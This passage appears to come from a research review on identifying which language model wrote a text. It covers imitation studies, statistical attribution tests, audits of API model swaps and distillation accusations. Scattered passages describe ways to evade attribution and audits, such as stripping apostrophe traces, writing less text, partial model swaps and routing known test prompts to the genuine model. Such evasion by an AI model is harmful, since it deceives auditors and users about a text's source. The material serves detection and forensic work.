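Zeng and Nini then used six verification methods to compare the results with the target's known writing. They converted the scores into log-likelihood ratios, which are positive when the evidence favours the target as the author and negative when it favours someone else. The great majority were negative. One method, AdHominem, gave inconclusive values close to zero. None of the four prompts was consistently better than the others, so the elaborate ones had no consistent advantage over a single sentence. The evidence against the target as the author was strongest for imitated tweets and weakest for imitated emails.

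Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For Enron emails, one method, LUAR, had a rejection rate 69% higher in relative terms for the imitations. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and were less repetitive than the target authors' texts in all three collections, which is a likely reason for the difference. People reuse favourite words and phrases, and GPT-4o did this too little. Some of the methods may therefore have been detecting machine-written text in general as well as checking for the target's style.

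These results have a fairly narrow basis, because the study used only three source texts and every imitation within a collection rewrote the same one. Zeng and Nini also kept GPT-4o's default sampling settings, which affect how varied its vocabulary is, and did not let the model revise its texts in response to the verification scores.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) appear at first to have found the opposite for emails. They gave six models a summary of a real text and five other samples of its author's writing, and told them to write the text in that author's style. The 400 authors wrote news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. The table shows the results for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without the five samples.

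| Test and condition | News | Emails | Forums | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier says "same author": five samples | 97.4% | 96.4% | 65.9% | 21.3% |
| Verifier says "same author": no samples | 93.9% | 86.0% | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Author among a classifier's top five: five samples | 92.2% | 59.6% | 35.6% | 44.3% |
| Author among a classifier's top five: no samples | 87.7% | 28.9% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
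| AI detector says "human": five samples | 20.5% | 54.3% | 20.8% | 18.7% |
| AI detector says "human": no samples | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Shared content probably explains much of the apparently near-perfect imitation of journalists and email writers in the first row. In the second row, Gemini passed the verification test for 93.9% of news articles without having seen any of the author's writing, so it had no samples of the style to imitate. It did have a summary of the original article, and the verifier compared its text with that same article.

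This also helps explain the conflict with the results of Zeng and Nini, who used emails from the same company. Their imitations kept the content of someone else's text, and three of their six methods replaced most topic words with grammatical labels before the comparison. Without these clues, the imitations mostly failed.

Comparing results with and without samples is a better measure of imitation. By that measure, Gemini did learn something. With samples, the share of its emails for which the classifier put the right author in its top five rose from 28.9% to 59.6%. Going from two samples to ten barely helped. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text reduced the top-five figure for emails from 69.3% to 36.0%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of the author's range. The detector still labelled most of the texts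 in every genre as AI-written, apart from Gemini's emails.

A third comparison, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used six newer models and 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their consistent style. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. An imitation counted as successful if a program that measures stylistic distance placed it close enough to the reviewer's own texts to pass as the same person's. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

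Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Under each of two prompts, it repeated around 700 sentences from the reviews word for word, although one prompt forbade this. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between two halves of their own reviews. In one case, Gemini took a reviewer's joke about not having thought of a brand before and changed only the product. Claude copied less than the reviewers repeated themselves, so its few successes are better evidence of real imitation.

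This study is also the most direct test of whether a model can be recognised while it imitates someone else. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the six models' imitations apart from one another and from the genuine reviews. It picked the right source out of seven 86.7% of the time, even though the test reviews imitated people who were not in the training data. Gemini was the hardest to recognise, and the classifier most often mistook its reviews for human ones, as one would expect, since it had copied from human reviews.

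At least part of this trace may be easy to remove. The classifier's 20 most useful features include six contractions, such as "I've" and "don't", each listed twice. This is probably because some texts used straight apostrophes and others used curly ones, and the classifier counted the two forms as different words. An imitator could remove that difference with a single find-and-replace.

Models may be better at imitating people whose writing they know from training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a Reddit forum and asked it to write as that user. Opus 5.5 could then name the user from at least one of the imitations for 74 of 166 accounts that it knew well (45%). Because the same model wrote and identified the imitations, it may have recognised its own idea of a user rather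 than the user's real style. Even so, the result suggests that failures to imitate obscure authors don't extend to familiar ones.

In the August experiment, a chatbot's name alone moved the score by only 6.2 points, even though the web is full of popular chatbots' output, which ought to make them familiar targets too. The models that wrote the text were from 2024 and 2025. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026, which may know one another's styles far better.

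### Getting closer than a prompt can

Training on a target's text usually works better than prompting. In the clearest example, from Sun and colleagues, a classifier could barely tell two base models apart after both were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Something similar may happen in commercial development. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 and other leading models usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. The researchers suggest that Moonshot and Alibaba may have trained their models on output from Claude and GPT, although the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

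Deliberately rewriting a finished text can also change which model appears to have written it. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter that led classifiers to attribute news summaries to a chosen model 70.2% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the best earlier rewriter.

### Fooling a classifier or matching a distribution

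Getting a classifier to attribute an imitation to the target model is much easier than matching the target's whole distribution of texts. A classifier uses only some of the differences between models, and the imitation only has to fall on the target's side of the decision boundary.

An imitator can copy a conspicuous habit of another writer without copying how that writer uses it. Zeng and Nini describe a murder case in which this happened. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie while they were travelling and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists found that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

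A model that works from a few examples can make the opposite mistake and overdo a habit. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of Claude's answers and 5% of ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT sees three of Claude's answers before each request. If ChatGPT uses the phrase whenever at least one of them contains it, the phrase will appear in 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of its imitations. A classifier that relies on this phrase will then attribute about 66% of the imitations to Claude, but only 30% of Claude's own answers. Anyone with 100 imitations could still see the difference, because about 66 would contain the phrase, and 100 genuine answers would almost never contain it that often.

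A better test of an imitation is to train a new classifier to separate the producer's imitations from the target's own answers to the same requests, using equal numbers of each. If the imitation were exact, no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples, except by luck. If a classifier has an accuracy of a, the share of the target's answers that it labels as the target's is 2a − 1 higher than the share of imitations that it labels that way. At an accuracy of 90%, the difference is 80 percentage points. A low accuracy proves much less, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

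The August experiment did not include this test. It trained its classifiers only on ordinary answers, so they could measure how much an imitation resembled the target but could not learn the habits peculiar to imitations. Gemini's imitations of GPT-4o moved about halfway towards the target by that measure. A classifier trained on those imitations might still easily tell them apart from GPT-4o's own answers.

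## How much does a text reveal once imitation is possible?

The imitations researchers have measured fall well short of their targets, but better prompts or further training could narrow the gap. To work out how much evidence a text would then give about which model wrote it, we need a measure of evidence that applies to both poor and perfect imitations.

### Measuring the evidence in a text

Suppose an investigator knows that either model A or model B wrote a text. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the text if A wrote it, divided by its probability if B did:

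LR(text) = P_A(text) / P_B(text).

By Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies the initial odds of A against B by this ratio to get the new odds. If the two models were equally likely at the start, a ratio of 4 raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%. If B was nine times as likely as A at the start, the same ratio gives odds of 4 to 9, so A's probability is only 31%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

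The likelihood ratio concerns a single text. Total variation distance compares everything the two models write:

TV = ½ Σ |P_A(text) − P_B(text)|, added up over all texts.

The total variation distance (TV) between models A and B runs from 0, when they are equally likely to produce any given text, to 1, when no text could come from both. If each model is equally likely to have been chosen to write the text, an investigator who always names the one that gives it the higher probability is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, and no other method does better. A classifier's accuracy therefore sets a lower limit on the distance. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell ChatGPT from DeepSeek 97.2% of the time, so the distance between those two chatbots' ordinary answers was at least about 0.94.

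Mutual information, measured in bits, is the average amount by which reading a text reduces uncertainty about its source. With two equally likely models, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so a text can remove at most 1 bit.

By all three measures, texts reveal nothing about which model wrote them exactly when the two models give every text the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every text, and the distance and the mutual information are both 0. Equal support is a much weaker condition, because it means only that the likelihood ratio is never zero or infinite.

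If the investigator doesn't know the prompt, these probabilities have to be averages over the prompts each model might have received:

P_A(text) = Σ P(prompt | somebody used A) × P_A(text | prompt), added up over all prompts.

For example, suppose a phrase appears in 80% of A's ordinary answers and 20% of B's, and each model matches the other's rate exactly when a user asks it to imitate the other. If half of all requests ask for imitation, the phrase appears in 50% of both models' texts, so finding it doesn't help tell them apart. If only a tenth of requests do, the rates are 74% and 26%, and the phrase is about 2.8 times as likely in A's texts as in B's. If the investigator knows that nobody asked for imitation, it is four times as likely. How much the phrase reveals therefore depends on how often people ask for imitation, as well as on whether the models can do it.

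The kinds of prompts each model receives can also help identify which one wrote a text. If people use A mainly for programming and B mainly for letters, a computer program is more likely to come from A, even if both models would write the same program when asked.

### Random strings from the one-letter models

The two models in Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle's Theorem 7 can write exactly the same strings of x, and an adversary who controls the order of the strings can hide their source. But if the strings are random draws, each one provides some evidence of which model wrote it. Half of model 1's strings have an even length, compared with one-sixth of model 2's. The likelihood ratio depends only on whether the length is even or odd. An even length favours model 1 by 3 to 1, and an odd length favours model 2 by 5 to 3.

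The total variation distance is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If the models are equally likely at the start, the best guess from one string is model 1 if the string is even and model 2 if it is odd, and this guess is right two-thirds of the time. An even string leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which model wrote it, and an odd string leaves 0.95. Even strings appear a third of the time overall, so the average is 0.91 bits. One string therefore reduces the initial 1 bit of uncertainty by about 0.09 bits on average.

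With several independent strings, the investigator multiplies their likelihood ratios or, equivalently, adds the logarithms. If model 1 is writing, the average contribution of each string is

½ ln 3 + ½ ln(3/5) ≈ 0.294.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how fast evidence for the true source accumulates. After about 16 strings, the expected log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 99, or about 4.6, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99 to 1. If model 2 is writing, the average is 0.243 per string, and reaching the same level takes about 19 strings.

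A given set of strings may provide more or less evidence than expected. The ratio is 110 to 1 in favour of model 1 if 8 of 16 strings are even, but only 4.4 to 1 if 6 are. About one time in ten, model 1 produces five or fewer even strings out of 16, and the evidence then favours model 2. With 40 strings, the best guess is wrong slightly less than 1% of the time.

### How possible imitation limits the evidence

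Now suppose that anyone who uses model 2 has a probability q of telling it to imitate model 1 throughout the text, and that it can do so exactly. Here the text is a whole sequence of strings, with probability P₁ under model 1 and P₂ under model 2 when it isn't imitating. If somebody used model 2, the probability of the text is (1 − q)P₂ + qP₁, so the likelihood ratio in favour of model 1 is

LR = P₁ / ((1 − q)P₂ + qP₁) = 1 / (q + (1 − q)P₂/P₁).

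As a text in model 1's style gets longer, P₂/P₁ shrinks towards zero but q stays the same, so the ratio never exceeds 1/q. The table gives the ratio for sequences in which half the strings are even, which is typical of model 1.

| Probability of imitation, q | 2 strings | 16 strings | 40 strings | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 110 | 127,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 53 | 99.9 | 100 |
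| 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the two models are equally likely at the start, a long text in model 1's style makes model 1 99% probable when q is 0.01 and 91% probable when q is 0.1. When q is 1, the probability stays at 50%. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle's conclusion that a text gives no information therefore holds in this example only if everyone who uses model 2 makes it imitate model 1. Showing that model 2 can imitate model 1 establishes only that q could be above zero.

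Averaged over all long texts, the best guess is right 99.5% of the time when q is 0.01 and 95% when q is 0.1, because it fails only when model 2 is imitating. Out of a possible 1 bit of information about which model wrote it, a long text gives an average of 0.96 bits when q is 0.01 and 0.76 bits when q is 0.1.

The limit applies only to evidence for model 1. A long text in model 2's style can favour model 2 by any amount, because model 1 never imitates model 2 in this example. If each model imitates the other with probability q, and q is below one half, the ratio can favour either model by at most (1 − q)/q. At q = 0.1, that is 9 to 1. At q = 0.5, every text has a ratio of 1, so no text helps identify which model wrote it, even though each model writes in its own style half the time.

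Investigators will seldom know q, but they only need an upper limit on it. For a text that favours model 1, the ratio falls as q rises, so if q is at most 0.1, the 16 strings in the table favour model 1 by at least 9.2 to 1. A reasonable limit could be very low for a student who pasted an answer into an essay, but might be close to 1 for somebody trying to frame a rival company's model.

The same calculation works for a classifier's labels. If the errors of Sun and colleagues' classifier were evenly split, it was 35 times as likely to label a ChatGPT answer "ChatGPT" as to give a DeepSeek answer that label. If one in ten DeepSeek users had gotten it to imitate ChatGPT perfectly, the ratio would fall to about 8.

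The 1/q limit assumes that one decision to imitate covers the whole text. If model 2's users decided separately for each string, with q = 0.1, a fifth of its strings would be even. The evidence would grow without limit, and the expected log-likelihood ratio would reach 99 to 1 after about 21 strings instead of 16. A thousand posts by unconnected people can therefore provide much more evidence than a thousand posts written under one standing instruction, which could all be imitations.

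### Imperfect imitation

If the imitation isn't exact, the 1/q limit no longer holds. Suppose that 45% of model 2's imitated strings are even, instead of the 50% that an exact imitation would have. Calling the probability of the text under this imitation P_im, the likelihood ratio becomes

LR = P₁ / ((1 − q)P₂ + qP_im).

Both terms in the denominator now shrink relative to P₁ when model 1 is writing. With q = 0.1 and half the strings even, the ratio is 12 after 40 strings, 17 after 100, 123 after 500 and about 1,500 after 1,000. The ratio rises quickly at first because model 2's ordinary style is easy to rule out. It then almost levels off near 10 and grows more slowly as the small flaw in the imitation becomes detectable.

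The chatbots that imitated one another in August 2026 covered less than a third of the distance to the target on average, even with three examples. Their imitations therefore probably had much larger flaws than this. But to use the formula, an investigator needs to know how the imitations differ from the target's own texts, and so has to study imitations as well as ordinary answers.

### The log-perplexity test

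With real models, an investigator can calculate a likelihood ratio directly from the probabilities the models assign to each token. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, developed two tests based on log-perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text of N tokens is to a model:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln P(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.2, the log-perplexity is 1.61. More predictable texts have lower values.

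The first test compares two lists of models, such as those a company has approved and those it has banned. It attributes the text to the banned list if some banned model has a lower log-perplexity than every approved one. With one model on each list, this is the same as checking whether the likelihood ratio is above 1, because the logarithm of that ratio is N times the difference in log-perplexity.

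If B wrote the text, A's log-perplexity exceeds B's on average by the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. Radvand and colleagues assume that this divergence, averaged over the text, never falls below some positive minimum, whichever model wrote it. They then prove that the probability of wrongly attributing a text to a banned model and the probability of failing to detect one both fall exponentially as the text gets longer. They note that some such assumption is unavoidable, since no test can distinguish identical distributions.

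They also prove a limit on what any test can achieve. If each token is an independent draw, the two error probabilities add up to at least

½ e^(−N × D), where D is the KL divergence per token.

By this formula, if a very good imitation diverges from the target by 0.001 per token, no test can bring both error rates down to 1% with fewer than about 3,200 tokens. An imitator can therefore avoid identification by improving the imitation or by writing less.

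Guaranteeing the test's accuracy takes more text than the test needs in practice. Radvand and colleagues calculate the guaranteed lengths for a version that treats any token probability below 0.001 as 0.001, with a correction, so that a single odd word can't decide the result. This version needs 440 tokens to choose between two models with at most a 1% chance of either error, and 660 tokens for 0.1%. These figures assume that the models' adjusted scores differ by an average of 1 per token, which the researchers consider typical of the difference between human and AI text under a fixed model. Two language models may well differ by less, and the required length grows with the inverse square of the difference. At a difference of 0.1, the 1% guarantee would take about 44,000 tokens.

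The number of candidates matters much less than how similar they are. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle estimate that people could make more than 30,000 variants by fine-tuning each open model on at most one available dataset, and that this number doubles about every six months. They argue that this growth makes exhaustive attribution infeasible. But in the guarantee above, the text length needed to keep the risk of a false accusation below 1% grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It rises from 440 tokens with one banned model to about 1,420 with 30,000, and each further doubling adds 66. The greater difficulty is that many of these variants would be near-copies of one another, with differences far smaller than 1. The investigator would also need to obtain every variant and run it on the text.

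The second test is for cases where A is the only known candidate and the text could instead come from a person or any other model. It compares the text's log-perplexity under A with A's average entropy over the same text, which is the log-perplexity we would expect if A had written it. If the difference is small enough, the test attributes the text to A. This test requires the stronger assumption that text from any other source has a clearly different average log-perplexity under A. With a difference of 1 per token after the same adjustment, 506 tokens guarantee errors of at most 1%, and 726 guarantee at most 0.1%.

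The two models in Theorem 7 show why the stronger assumption matters. Here each string counts as one token, and model 1 is the suspect. Model 1 gives x and xx a probability of 3/8 each, and xxx and xxxx a probability of 3/32 each. Model 2 gives more probability to the odd-length string in each such pair, but the pair's total probability is the same as under model 1. Model 2's strings are therefore just as predictable under model 1 as model 1's own, and the second test can't tell the sources apart, however many strings it has. The first test can, because it also uses model 2's probabilities. The second test would work if model 2 were the suspect, since the average log-perplexity would then differ by 0.54 per string. An imitator might similarly pass the second test by matching how predictable the target's text is, without matching its choice of words.

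Radvand and colleagues tried the first test on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages and had it write a 300-token version of each. In each comparison, one model was the suspect and the other three were the alternatives. The test wrongly identified the suspect at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of the suspect's texts, except when the suspect was Llama 3, where it missed 14% of the news articles and 10% of the Wikipedia-style passages. The researchers attribute these errors to Llama 3's resemblance to Llama 2.

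They also report that 30 to 150 tokens are usually enough for the second test to approach its best performance. But those experiments compared a model's text with human writing, so they don't show how much text it takes to tell two models apart.

### When the probabilities or the prompt are unknown

Token probabilities are available for open models and through some commercial services, but not through others, such as Anthropic's interface for Claude. Where they are unavailable, Radvand and colleagues estimate them by asking the model for the next token many times at each position in the text. With 1,000 samples per position, a 300-token text takes 300,000 samples.

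They tested this approach on telling model-written text from human text, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human texts. It caught 92% to 100% of the stories by three models, but only 24% to 50% of the Wikipedia-style passages. With exact probabilities, it caught 48% to 87% of those passages. The results with 1,000 samples are purely empirical, because the theoretical guarantee would require far more. For a 300-token text, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an average KL divergence of 1 per token, their formula gives at least 4 × 10¹⁴ samples per position, even if the investigator accepts a 1% chance of a sampling failure for each model.

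Both tests also calculate probabilities given the prompt. The researchers knew the prompt in their attribution experiments, but an investigator who has only a published article would have to guess it. A wrong guess changes the probabilities and can make the true source look unlikely.

An undisclosed request for imitation is a more serious problem. Suppose somebody asked B to answer a question in A's style, and the investigator scores the answer as a reply to the question alone. The first test then compares A's and B's ordinary probabilities, but B wrote the text under a different prompt, so the error guarantees no longer apply. If the imitation is exact, the test will usually name A, and a longer text will make that result look more certain. For 100 strings from the one-letter models, half of them even, a calculation that ignores imitation gives a ratio of nearly 6 × 10¹² to 1 in favour of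 model 1. If model 2 had a 10% chance of imitating model 1 exactly, the correct ratio is 10 to 1.

Editing creates a similar problem, because an edited text no longer follows the probabilities of the model that wrote it. Radvand and colleagues measured the effect in a separate experiment on telling AI text from human text, using a small stand-in model to score the texts. When their method wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 82.5% of unedited AI texts, 74.2% of paraphrased ones and 48.6% of those in which a program had replaced words with synonyms.

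### Testing a large set of texts

Sometimes an investigator has many texts that answer the same prompt and wants to know whether one suspect model wrote most of them. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, treat this as a problem in distribution testing, the branch of statistics for judging whether a set of samples could plausibly come from a given distribution. They released their method, Anubis, in June 2025 and tested it on code.

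Anubis requires the texts, the suspect model's probability for each, and the ability to draw new texts from the suspect. Samples alone would not be enough, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token texts, and even an enormous sample would miss nearly all of them.

Anubis first draws as many new texts from the suspect as there are texts to test. It then sorts both sets into buckets by their probability under the suspect, with each bucket covering a factor of two, such as 1/8 to 1/4. A global test checks whether the two sets are spread across the buckets in similar proportions. A local test compares how often each exact text appears in the two sets within each bucket. Anubis accepts the suspect as the source only if the texts pass both tests.

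The one-letter models show why it needs both a global and a local test. With model 1 as the suspect, x and xx fall into the same bucket, as do xxx and xxxx. The two models are equally likely to produce a text in any given bucket, so the global test finds no difference between them. The second log-perplexity test fails for the same reason. The local test succeeds because x makes up half of the first bucket for model 1 and five-sixths for model 2.

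The local test depends on repeats, however. If a text appears z₁ times in one set and z₂ times in the other, it adds

((z₁ − z₂)² − z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ + z₂)

to the test's score. A text that appears only once in total adds (1 − 1)/1 = 0. Short programs may recur among 2,000 answers to a simple problem, but two long articles will hardly ever be identical. For long articles, the local test would therefore contribute almost nothing, leaving only the global test and its blind spot.

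Canonne and colleagues also state a theoretical guarantee for an idealised version of the method. With enough samples, the idealised test can distinguish a source within a small ℓ₁ distance ε₁ of the suspect (ℓ₁ distance is twice the total variation distance) from one at least a larger distance ε₂ away, with probability at least 4/5. Even in the easiest case, the number of samples grows with the square root of the number of possible texts. For 20-token texts, that square root would be about 10⁴⁷. The theorem also requires the suspect's distribution to be fairly even over all possible texts, whereas language models give most strings almost no probability. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the experiments, which used far fewer samples.

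In those experiments, the suspects were two small programming models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma. They and a third model, Stable Code, each wrote 2,000 solutions to each of 164 short Python problems. The researchers mixed each suspect's solutions with Stable Code's in different proportions and tested whether Anubis could separate sets that came mostly from the suspect from sets with few of its solutions. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen set from the first group scores higher than one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was above 0.9 when the suspect had written at least 90% of the solutions in the first group's sets and at most 20% in the second's. Accuracy fell as the proportions became more similar or the number of solutions dropped, although the researchers describe the results with 1,000 solutions as at least 80% reliable.

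These results are encouraging for an investigator who has a large set of answers and knows the prompt behind them. A disinformation campaign would probably provide neither, since its articles would cover different subjects and come from unknown prompts. A rejection also wouldn't prove that another model imitated the suspect. Given enough samples, Anubis may reject the suspect if another model imitates it imperfectly. But it may also reject the suspect if the suspect wrote the texts under an unusual prompt, because it compares them with what the suspect writes under the prompt the investigator supplied.

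## What can identify the source model in practice?

The ways to identify a source model depend on what an investigator has besides the text. Someone who finds an article online usually can't get more text from the same source under the same conditions. A customer testing a paid service can send it as many prompts as they like, and the company that runs a model can search its own records.

### An article found online

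Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle's estimate of more than 30,000 possible sources comes from a formula for the number of candidate models at time t:

N(t) = C(t) + O(t) × [1 + D(t)],

where C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of datasets. A closed model counts once. An open model counts once in its original form and once more for every dataset on which somebody could fine-tune it. Cebrian and Telle took their figures from a Stanford catalogue that listed 359 language models and 112 datasets in January 2025. The formula gives just over 30,000 if about 265 of those models were open.

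The formula counts every model that could exist, including variants that nobody has made and that therefore can't have written the text. It leaves out variants trained on private data, which a careful attacker might prefer. The true number of candidates could therefore be much lower or higher than the formula gives.

Even an exact count of the candidate models would be a poor guide to the difficulty, because they are not equally likely. Suppose ten popular models produce 90% of all AI-written articles in equal shares, and 29,990 obscure variants produce the other 10%. The uncertainty about the source is 4.9 bits, the same as for about 31 equally likely models. If all 30,000 were equally likely, it would be 14.9 bits. Doubling the number of obscure variants while their combined share stays at 10% adds only 0.1 bits. An attacker may choose an obscure model on purpose, so investigators of a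 disinformation campaign should give such models more weight, but they still shouldn't treat all 30,000 as equally likely.

Computation is also less of an obstacle than Cebrian and Telle suggest. The models in their catalogue have about 22 trillion parameters in total. At one arithmetic operation per parameter per token, calculating the probability of a 100,000-token text under all of them takes 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The supercomputer Frontier can perform 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per second, so it would finish in 1.3 seconds, although the paper's introduction says "minutes". Real calculations take several times more computation, as Cebrian and Telle acknowledge. But 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, and even 30,000 model variants of the same average size would take less than two minutes on the same assumptions.

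An investigation needs to test only the suspicious texts. For 10,000 novel-length texts a day, the paper estimates 3.6 hours of Frontier's time. It reaches its figure of 200 years by assuming that somebody wants to test everything Americans generate in a year.

Obtaining the candidate models is harder than running them, because investigators can't download closed models or private variants. From a single article, they can realistically only judge one family of popular models to be a more likely source than others.

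### Testing a service that names its model

An API lets programs send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Many companies sell API access to the same open models, and a dishonest seller could save money by running a cheaper model under the advertised model's name.

A customer who suspects this has an easier problem than someone trying to identify the source of an anonymous article, because the customer only needs to know whether the answers come from the advertised model. They can choose the prompts, repeat them, and, if the advertised model is open, run a genuine copy on the same prompts. The answers are also random draws from whatever model the seller is running, so their frequencies provide evidence about which model it is, as in Horning's theorem.

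Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends each prompt about ten times to both the API and the genuine model, then compares pairs of answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If m is the average number of matches, the test calculates

m(genuine, genuine) + m(API, API) − 2 × m(genuine, API).

This quantity is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose the genuine model answers a question with "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two genuine answers match with probability 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a genuine answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the distributions were identical.

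Small samples differ by chance, so the tester needs to know what distance to expect from an API that serves the advertised model. The tester can estimate this by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the API. Because the test compares each position separately, it can miss models that use the same tokens at the same positions but combine them differently.

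In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, the test detected altered versions of a model a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. When the researchers swapped in a different model altogether, the test always detected the swap, except for some pairs of Llama models, which it distinguished about three-quarters of the time.

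They then tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. Eleven differed detectably from the versions Meta had published, and each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers also appeared less varied than they should have been, which an undisclosed sampling setting could explain, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

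### Hidden swaps and honest differences

A seller can make a swap harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a quantised copy supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test flagged the API hardly more often than it would flag an API that served only the genuine model. Style classifiers of the type Sun and colleagues used to recognise chatbots were right about 50% of the time when they had to tell a model from its quantised copy, which is no better than guessing. A seller might also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

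Token probabilities are more sensitive, but sellers can withhold them, and the probabilities vary with hardware and software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several API services and to their own copies of the same two models, always taking the most probable token. No answer from the services exactly matched the local one. A test that treats every difference as evidence of a swapped model would therefore flag honest sellers.

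In *API-TAIL*, a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish model swaps from legitimate differences in configuration. They measure how improbable each answer is under the genuine model, subtract the amount expected at a given temperature, and divide by the standard deviation. They then choose the temperature that brings the sum of these scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of settings that shift all the scores together. If the seller used another model for one request in ten, some of those answers should still have high scores, so the method counts the scores above 3. It flags the seller if this count is higher than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

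The table shows how often the method detected a substitute model that supplied 10% of 200 answers in place of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were sampled at a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and were sampled with the seller's default settings.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
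| Previous release, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller relative, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are for the same model, but their results for long answers differ completely. So how a company runs a model can affect the results as much as the choice of model. For comparison, in the short-answer setting, an adapted version of the test from Gao and colleagues never detected the previous release served by another company.

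The method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 real endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. This low rate depended on anticipating the configurations honest sellers use. When the researchers left out configurations that discourage repetition, the method wrongly flagged the developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer tests. The method also requires the genuine model's parameters, so customers can't use it to check a service that claims to run Claude or GPT.

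For closed models, testers can compare a service with the developer's official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for three unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They sent prompts designed to bring out differences between models, then found the known model whose answers were most similar. For 11 of 24 endpoints, the closest match was a model other than the advertised one. In a separate trial with known models, the method wrongly failed 3% of cases in which the model was the one claimed. At that rate, about one of the 24 endpoints should have failed if all of them served the advertised model.

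Some of the 11 mismatches are more convincing than others. Seven pointed to another model from the same developer, and such models are the easiest to confuse. Two of these pointed to larger, more expensive versions, which would be an odd choice for a seller trying to save money. The other four pointed to another developer's model. For example, two services sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues say that such a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that it doesn't establish the seller's intent.

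A correct match doesn't guarantee equivalent service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why.

### Was one model trained on another's output?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic said they had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

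Most of the evidence linking the accounts to the developers came from account and network records. Anthropic cites IP addresses, request metadata and details of the infrastructure behind the accounts. It says it used the metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that the metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Some of the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

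The text evidence was in the prompts. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent very similar requests tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's prompts, for instance, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful training material. This pattern suggests that the senders wanted the answers for training, but it doesn't identify them.

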